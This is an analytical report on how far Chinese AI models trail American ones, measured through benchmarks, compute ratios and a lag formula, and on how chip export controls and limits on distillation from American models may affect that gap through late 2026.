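Mathematics tests alone would understate the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because both models score near the maximum and differ by 3 per cent or less. On the last three tests, DeepSeek's score is 42 to 55 per cent lower. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, so its odds of solving a task are about 12 times DeepSeek's. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

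Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01, who points out that none of them covered computer security and few covered mathematics. A week after the model's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

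The choice of index matters more than the choice between months and percentages. scaling01 put Kimi K3 one to two months behind on the version of Artificial Analysis's index used at the time, which gave 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On the ECI, it was four to five months behind. That ECI score was preliminary and relied partly on Moonshot's own results, but later security tests also indicated that Kimi K3 had not caught up.

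### Testing the lag formula

GPT-5 allows a reasonable test of the formula lag = ln k / ln g, where k is the compute gap and g the yearly growth in effective compute, because Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of both GPT-5 and its Chinese contemporaries. It puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the best Chinese model at the time, at 4.8 × 10^24. The ratio is about 14. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the predicted lag is:

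ln 14 / ln 12 = 1.06 years, or about 13 months

Chinese developers actually needed about eight and a half months, so they caught up about a third sooner than the formula predicts.

The gap in points was also smaller than expected. Among Meta's models, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 9 ECI points. At that rate, a 14-fold compute gap would have put Qwen3-235B-Thinking about 10 points behind GPT-5, but it was about 5 points behind.

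The weakest part of the test is the estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which Epoch AI puts between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Over that range, the formula predicts a lag of 7 to 18 months, so the result doesn't refute the formula.

The same figures can be used to estimate how fast training efficiency improved. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain V4-Pro, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5. If the two models are about equally capable, as CAISI found, the compute needed to reach that level fell 15-fold a year, compared with the threefold a year that the formula assumes. This is close to the median of 16-fold that MIRI found for catching up with existing models. But the estimate for GPT-5 is uncertain. The low end of its range would give a threefold fall a year, in line with the formula, and the high end would give a 70-fold fall.

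Other compute ratios give very different predictions:

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic and ByteDance's Seed team, total compute, end of 2026 | 5 | 8 months |
| Computing power outside and within China's reach | 6 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, training compute | 14 | 13 months |
| OpenAI or Anthropic and DeepSeek, total compute, end of 2026 | 36 | 17 months |
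| Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, training compute | 104 | 22 months |

The figures for the end of 2026 are projections by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Huxiu. The Center expects OpenAI and Anthropic to each have the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, and DeepSeek to have less than a thirty-sixth of that. The two smallest ratios are closest to the observed lag. But Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek made the models that first matched an American one, and ByteDance, which has the most compute of the Chinese developers in the table, made none of them.

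The formula fails most clearly for Grok 4. It gives a predicted lag of 22 months, but Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4's score in less than seven. The compute ratio in the formula reflected xAI's inefficient training as well as its advantage in chips. A lag prediction is only useful if the leader and the follower use their compute about equally well.

### What could explain the shorter lag

If the central estimate for GPT-5 is right, its compute advantage shrank from 14-fold to about 6-fold. Possible explanations are better methods, distillation, benchmark tuning and unreleased American models.

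Published methods helped Chinese developers save compute. scaling01 adds that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can see from the leader's models which directions work and skip much of the research that failed.

Distillation could account for the whole difference, since it would only have to save a factor of 2.4, which is within Epoch AI's tentative estimate. In a joint congressional report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025. The timing is weak evidence of distillation, as scaling01 admits, because better reinforcement learning or a few lucky projects could produce the same pattern.

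Tuning models to benchmarks makes a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. This probably explains much of the difference between the two-month lag implied by the tests DeepSeek chose and the eight-month lag implied by CAISI's. It is less likely to explain why CAISI's figure is below the predicted 13 months, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some private. Tuning may affect the ECI more, because the ECI relies more on public tests.

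American developers may also have been further ahead than their released models suggested. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not release Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public until June. Measuring the lag from the public release leaves out those three and a half months. Chinese developers also test their models before release, however, so this method understates the lag only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

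Either of the first two explanations could be enough on its own, but they overlap, because a distilled model also appears more efficient. Public data on compute and scores can't separate them.

The lag may be longer for the newest models. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI and extrapolated that Chinese models would reach this level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The projection relies on a short trend, but it is closer to the formula's 13 months than the lags observed so far are.

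### Do developers improve most where they are behind?

Competition could also narrow the gap by leading developers to work on their weak points. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied this with ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

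In one model, developers divide their investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. If further investment brings diminishing gains, a developer that is behind in a category can improve there more cheaply than the leader, which has used up the easy gains. Under certain conditions, the gaps then shrink towards zero.

To look for this pattern, they fitted the following equation to new releases:

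improvement = a + c + β × gap + error

The gap is a developer's distance from its best rival in a category before a release. A gap that is 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement (estimated β = 0.48), after accounting for the developer's usual improvement in the category (a) and the improvement of all developers in the category that quarter (c). The estimated β was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases and largest for weaker models.

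The ratings also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap between the leader and the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold.

Raman and colleagues warn that none of this shows that leaderboards cause convergence, because competition and model development influence each other. An improvement would also tend to follow a score that was low by chance, but their checks suggest that this can't explain the whole pattern. The equation removes each developer's usual progress and that of the field, so the value of 0.48 doesn't mean that developers close half their gap with each release.

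The study also doesn't compare the United States and China or include compute, so it can't show whether followers caught up through better methods, more chips or distillation. Votes may not reflect differences in how well models do difficult work. If two models answer an ordinary question well, people will have trouble choosing between them, even if only one could finish a week-long programming project.

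### What Chinese researchers said in January 2026

Chinese researchers were less optimistic than one would expect from many of the percentages. At the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing, speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups saw a less than 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic".

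They named computing power as the main obstacle. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said Chinese laboratories use most of their compute to serve customers, while OpenAI and others put enormous resources into research on the next generation. By the lag formula, a ratio of 10 to 100 would mean a lag of 11 to 22 months, again longer than the one measured that spring. But Lin was describing total compute, not the compute used for single training runs.

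Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI (Z.ai), said the gap might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. Anthropic's staff gained access to Mythos Preview about six weeks later, so he was at least right that the public rankings were incomplete.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed with the pessimists. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to how quickly Chinese firms had come to lead in electric cars. But he said China needed better chips and more willingness to take risks in research. eWeek quotes him as saying Chinese developers are experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes).

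These researchers know their own companies' budgets better than outsiders do. They also have an interest in blaming a shortage of chips, which is a convenient explanation for being behind and a reason for investors or the government to provide more chips.

### After the releases of late 2026

In January, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index. By 8 December 2026, the gap had grown to 18 points, Huxiu reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places.

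Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45 to 60 per cent and gave four complex agent tasks 55 per cent of the total. On this version, the American lead was 12 points at first and grew to 18 in six weeks, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. The gap has grown by 14 points since January. New models account for 6 of those points, and the other 8 come from the new tests and any change in the gap before late October.

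DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had very different results on the old and new kinds of test. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released the model in September. A few weeks later, the model scored 13 per cent on the new index's test of independent research, compared with 63 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On realistic software engineering, it scored 28 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The 3 per cent figure was therefore a poor guide to the model's performance on long, complex work.

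The 18 points are hard to convert into months because the new index has a short history. If American models kept gaining 7 points every six weeks, they would gain 18 points in less than four months. Those six weeks included major releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the usual pace is probably slower and the lag longer. A lag of six to nine months would fit both the earlier record and Ahmed's figure from November.

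Chinese models have also lost some of their cost advantage. In the spring, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven tests. In December, according to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

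## Changes in access as natural experiments: chip controls and limits on distillation

It is hard to tell why Chinese models trail American ones from the size of the gap over time, because chips, methods and help from American models all changed together. A sudden change in access to one of these could separate their effects. Cutting Chinese developers' supply of chips should widen the gap after a delay if hardware determines capability, while cutting their access to American models should widen it if they rely more on learning from those models. The US government has restricted China's access to chips in several steps since 2022, and American developers made their models harder to copy in 2026.

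Economists call an event a natural experiment when it changes one condition for some companies but not for others. Limits on distillation should affect developers sooner than chip controls. Chips that a developer already owns keep working, and leading developers train on chips up to about four years old, so a ban on sales stops a fleet from growing but doesn't shrink it. Losing access to a rival's model should hurt sooner because developers mostly use its answers in the last stages of training.

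The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the effect to expect. If a follower got no new chips for a year while the leader's compute grew fourfold, the compute gap would also grow fourfold. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that would add about seven months to the lag (ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years). Chinese developers rent about 1 million of their estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad, and losing access to all the rented chips would add only about two months. Chinese developers have taken from 6 to 14 months to match leading American models, so a two-month effect would be hard to detect.

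### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chip controls are really about AI, not semiconductors. But the rules have to define chips by technical limits, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that stay within them.

The first US rules, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links of its A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The change barely slowed training, since DeepSeek's H800s trained V3 almost as fast as H100s later trained a model of the same design. In October 2023, the US government barred both chips by removing link speed from the criteria, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them.

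Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculates at about 15 per cent of an H100's speed but reads its memory slightly faster, so it is poor for pretraining but good for running models. The US government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December 2025 the government also allowed sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

| Date | Change in access | Expected effect if hardware decides | What followed |
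|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US bars the A100 and H100 but not the A800 and H800 | Very little | Chinese models took 14 months to match GPT-4 and 6 to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| October 2023 | US bars the A800 and H800 but not the H20 | Wider gap from about 2025 | Lags of 7 to 9 months in 2025 and early 2026 |
| December 2025 | US allows the H200 | Narrower gap from late 2026 | Only about 40,000 chips arrived |
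| November 2026 | US requires licences for large-scale rental abroad | Wider gap from 2027 | Too early to tell |

The October 2023 rule is the best test of the hardware explanation before 2026, but its result is ambiguous. The lag rose from 6 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 9 months for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, then fell to 8 in April. A rise of that size could be chance, because the lag depends on when a few companies released their models.

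Two American think tanks made opposite forecasts in 2025. In May, RAND expected Chinese models to draw level within the year. In July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected the gap to widen as the controls increasingly held China back. At the end of the year the lag was about eight and a half months, slightly longer than in the summer, which weakly favours the CNAS forecast.

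Permission to sell the H200 to China could have been the clearest natural experiment, but with only 40,000 of the chips in China, it hardly took place. *The economics of compute export controls* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that, without chip exports, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that ratio to as little as 1.2. If developers' training compute followed the same ratios, the lag formula would predict a lag of less than one month, down from 15–19 months.

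### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers replaced much of the compute they lost to the controls. By the middle estimates, smuggled and rented chips together supply just over half of China's AI compute. By the same formula, losing both would add about three and a half months to the lag.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. This is a good argument against relying on the controls alone, but it doesn't show that chips matter little for capability, because developers that get around the controls still have the chips.

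Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described renting chips remotely through the cloud as the easiest option for companies that can't import them. In one such arrangement, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

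The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the worldwide spread of chips through a licensing system for every country, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) released a narrower rule against evading the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

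According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers a later change of use, so an operator can't install chips for other customers and then rent them to a Chinese company. Separately, most shipments of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

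The rule classes compute as significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than DeepSeek-V3's training took in 2024. A training run of 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the rough estimate for Kimi K3, would take them one to two years. Splitting the run between sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts linked data centers that work together as one.

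If the US government refuses most licences, the rule will end Chinese companies' large training runs on rented American chips but still allow smaller experiments. The large runs won't end at once, because data centers that already serve these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### How distillation saves compute

To distil a rival's model, a follower sends many questions to that model (the teacher) and collects the answers, often keeping only those that pass a check. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict these answers token by token.

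Distillation saves compute mostly by avoiding the trial and error of finding good answers. A model that solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to produce one correct solution for reinforcement learning. A teacher model that solves half of such problems needs about two, and those run on its provider's chips. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, explaining that an American model can answer a difficult question once and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer.

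Training on the answers is cheap too. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, recounts that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would come to 46 billion tokens. For a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives:

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (46 × 10^9) ≈ 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

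This is less than 0.3 per cent of the estimate for K3's pretraining. At the $30 per million tokens OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, the answers would cost about $1.4 million. Outsiders don't know how long the exchanges were or how many Moonshot used for training, but even answers ten times as long would require little compute.

This formula leaves out the teacher's training compute because it counts only operations on the student's parameters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes the same problem in regulations that add up a model's pretraining and post-training compute, since they often miss the compute behind distillation and synthetic data. But adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total would overcount. OpenAI would have trained GPT-5 for its paying customers anyway, and any number of students can learn from the same teacher. To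 measure how much a follower gained from a teacher, one would need to know how much compute it would have used to reach the same capability without one.

An experiment by Apple researchers shows how much depends on who pays for the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues trained many teachers and students of different sizes. Where a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the size of the student. Where they had to train a teacher for a single student, it was generally better to spend all the compute on the student. Distillation is therefore a bargain for a follower mainly because another company has already trained the teacher. (Their students saw the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, whereas customers of a closed model usually see only its text.)

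### What the student learns and what it misses

DeepSeek tested distillation against reinforcement learning in its 2025 paper on R1. It started twice from Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared mostly with R1. The percentages are for answers that were right on the first attempt:

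| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

Distillation closed 78 per cent of the gap with R1 in mathematics but only 43 per cent in science, where a model needs more factual knowledge. The student model scored lower than R1 on every test. R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the student, so a student of R1's size might come closer.

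*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) had earlier found a sharper limit. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70 per cent of these models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except in areas that their training examples covered well. Using a larger base model helped more than adding training examples.

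A follower can therefore use distillation to acquire particular skills, but it still needs its own chips to pretrain a strong base model. If it loses access to teacher models, its progress should slow first in reasoning, coding and agent work. A chip shortage should also limit the size of its models, and so how many facts they can store. Nobody has yet tested for this difference by comparing Chinese models from before and after a cut in access to chips or teacher models.

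### The dispute over how much distillation explains

In April 2026, a White House memorandum described the distillation of American models as a national security concern, according to the Atlantic Council. In July, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. China's commerce ministry also accused many American companies that month of having distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

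In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, and the ministry called the advisory an attempt to suppress competition. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson was defending the practice more than denying that it happened.

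Reuters' investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents leaves little doubt that distillation from American models is widespread in China. In a paper from November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. But most of the examples that AsiaOne describes involve small student models or teacher models that were no longer at the frontier, so they don't show how much of a flagship model's capability came from American models.

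People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

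The official's view is hard to accept for the whole period because the largest measured fall in the lag, from 14 months to 6, came in 2024. That was before developers had finished using the first reasoning models to train others to reason, and well before most of the documented industrial use of distillation. Distillation may explain more of what happened later, when Chinese developers caught up sooner than expected from the compute gap.

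### Z.ai and Moonshot in November 2026

In late November, Reuters reported the first signs that the new limits were slowing particular developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that the new chip rule could delay the model to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

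The chip rule can't have caused much of the original delay. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been almost finished, and data centers that already served Chinese companies still had three months to get a licence. Of the two cuts in access, the safeguards are the more likely cause. But GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of GLM-5, and training at that scale often goes wrong. Leading American developers miss their schedules too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

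Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an upgrade of a 750-billion-parameter model that it already had. By its own account, changes to the architecture make GLM-5.4 as capable as models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The company has also switched on part of a data center with Chinese chips, so it may be relying less on rented Nvidia chips.

Moonshot is more exposed because it trains its models on chips it rents abroad. People familiar with the company expect that losing all of this access would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, delaying Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. Moonshot is trying to avoid a complete cut-off by renting chips in Europe and approaching Chinese chipmakers.

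The forecast implies a larger effect on Moonshot than the two months estimated for China as a whole. A developer's lag grows by a month every month between releases, so its average lag is its lag at release plus half the interval between releases. If Moonshot's models trail by 5 months at release, doubling the interval from 6 months to 12 raises the average lag from 8 months to 11. If K4 arrives 6 months late and is no better than it would have been on time, the lag at release also grows by 6 months, which raises the average to 17.

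A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed its work, and the company has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Atlantic Council describes a similar problem in controls on spyware, where vendors move when one country tightens its rules. As long as one strong model is easy to copy, safeguards on the others set a follower back only by the difference in quality between the best model and the best one it can still copy.

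So the safeguards had probably begun to slow both companies by November, but the chip rule had not yet affected them. All of this comes from a few anonymous people, who may prefer to blame American restrictions for their companies' delays. None of them said how many weeks of delay the safeguards had caused.

The market for rented chips reacted quickly. According to The Business Times, Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Other causes could explain a fall of 7 per cent. But if Chinese demand does move out of these data centers, the rule will also widen the gap by making compute cheaper for everyone else.

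### What would happen if the leaders slowed down

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would look like if American developers deliberately slowed down to gain time for safety work. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. Homegrown capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models in research.

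Today's lag can't answer their question. A follower that stays eight months behind is progressing as fast as the leader, but some of that speed may come from the leader. Suppose the follower would progress at a fraction s of the leader's present speed if it lost all such help, and the leader slows to a fraction v. The follower then closes the eight months in 8 / (s − v) months, or never if s is no larger than v:

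| Follower's speed without American help | Leader stops | Leader continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 11 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 16 months | Gap stays the same |
| 25% | 32 months | Gap widens |

A follower can catch up sooner if it keeps its access to the leader's existing models. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind catches up 12 months after the leader stops. If it lost access to the leader's knowledge when the leader stopped, it would keep only 19 per cent of its former speed and need about 32 months. Distillation could therefore matter more during a slowdown than it does now. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and is relatively easy to restrict.

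Compute determines how fast a developer can improve its models through its own research. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, the American developer could match the Chinese developer's pace with less than a third of its compute. But Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase it by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods.

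Whether a capability is homegrown or US-derived is a separate question from whether it comes from hardware or knowledge. A smuggled H100 is American hardware, and a Chinese researcher's new training method is homegrown knowledge. Legally bought or rented Nvidia chips supply about half of China's AI compute but don't fit neatly into either the homegrown or the US-derived category. Evidence that Chinese models depend heavily on American inputs therefore doesn't show whether chips matter a great deal or very little, because those inputs could be hardware or knowledge.

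### Why no episode isolates hardware

Other factors changed along with chip supply. While the controls tightened, the share of Chinese AI compute that came from domestic chips grew from under 10 per cent in 2024 to an expected 30 to 40 per cent in 2026, developers published methods that save compute, and distillation spread. A stable lag in capability could therefore mean either that chips hardly matter or that these changes offset the loss of chips.

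Limited capital also keeps Chinese developers, especially start-ups, short of compute, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Microsoft's capital spending on AI in 2025 alone, about $80 billion, was 1.5 times what Alibaba plans to invest over three years. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. MiniMax and Z.ai would have had far less compute than Anthropic even without export controls, so lifting the controls wouldn't show what happens when the compute gap disappears.

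There is also no good comparison group, because every large Chinese developer faces the same controls, and American developers, who are not subject to them, differ from Chinese developers in many other ways. Another problem is that Artificial Analysis revised its index three weeks before the November rule took effect. The revision made the measured gap jump, for reasons unrelated to chips or distillation.

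The November rule could still provide a better test than earlier ones, because it affects Chinese developers unequally. If rented hardware matters most, Moonshot should fall behind Z.ai and other developers with more chips at home after the licence deadline in February 2027. If distillation matters most, all of them should slow down as safeguards improve, whatever chips they use. The comparison will be weaker if Moonshot finds enough chips in Europe, if the US government grants many licences, or if Z.ai has trouble training on its Chinese chips.
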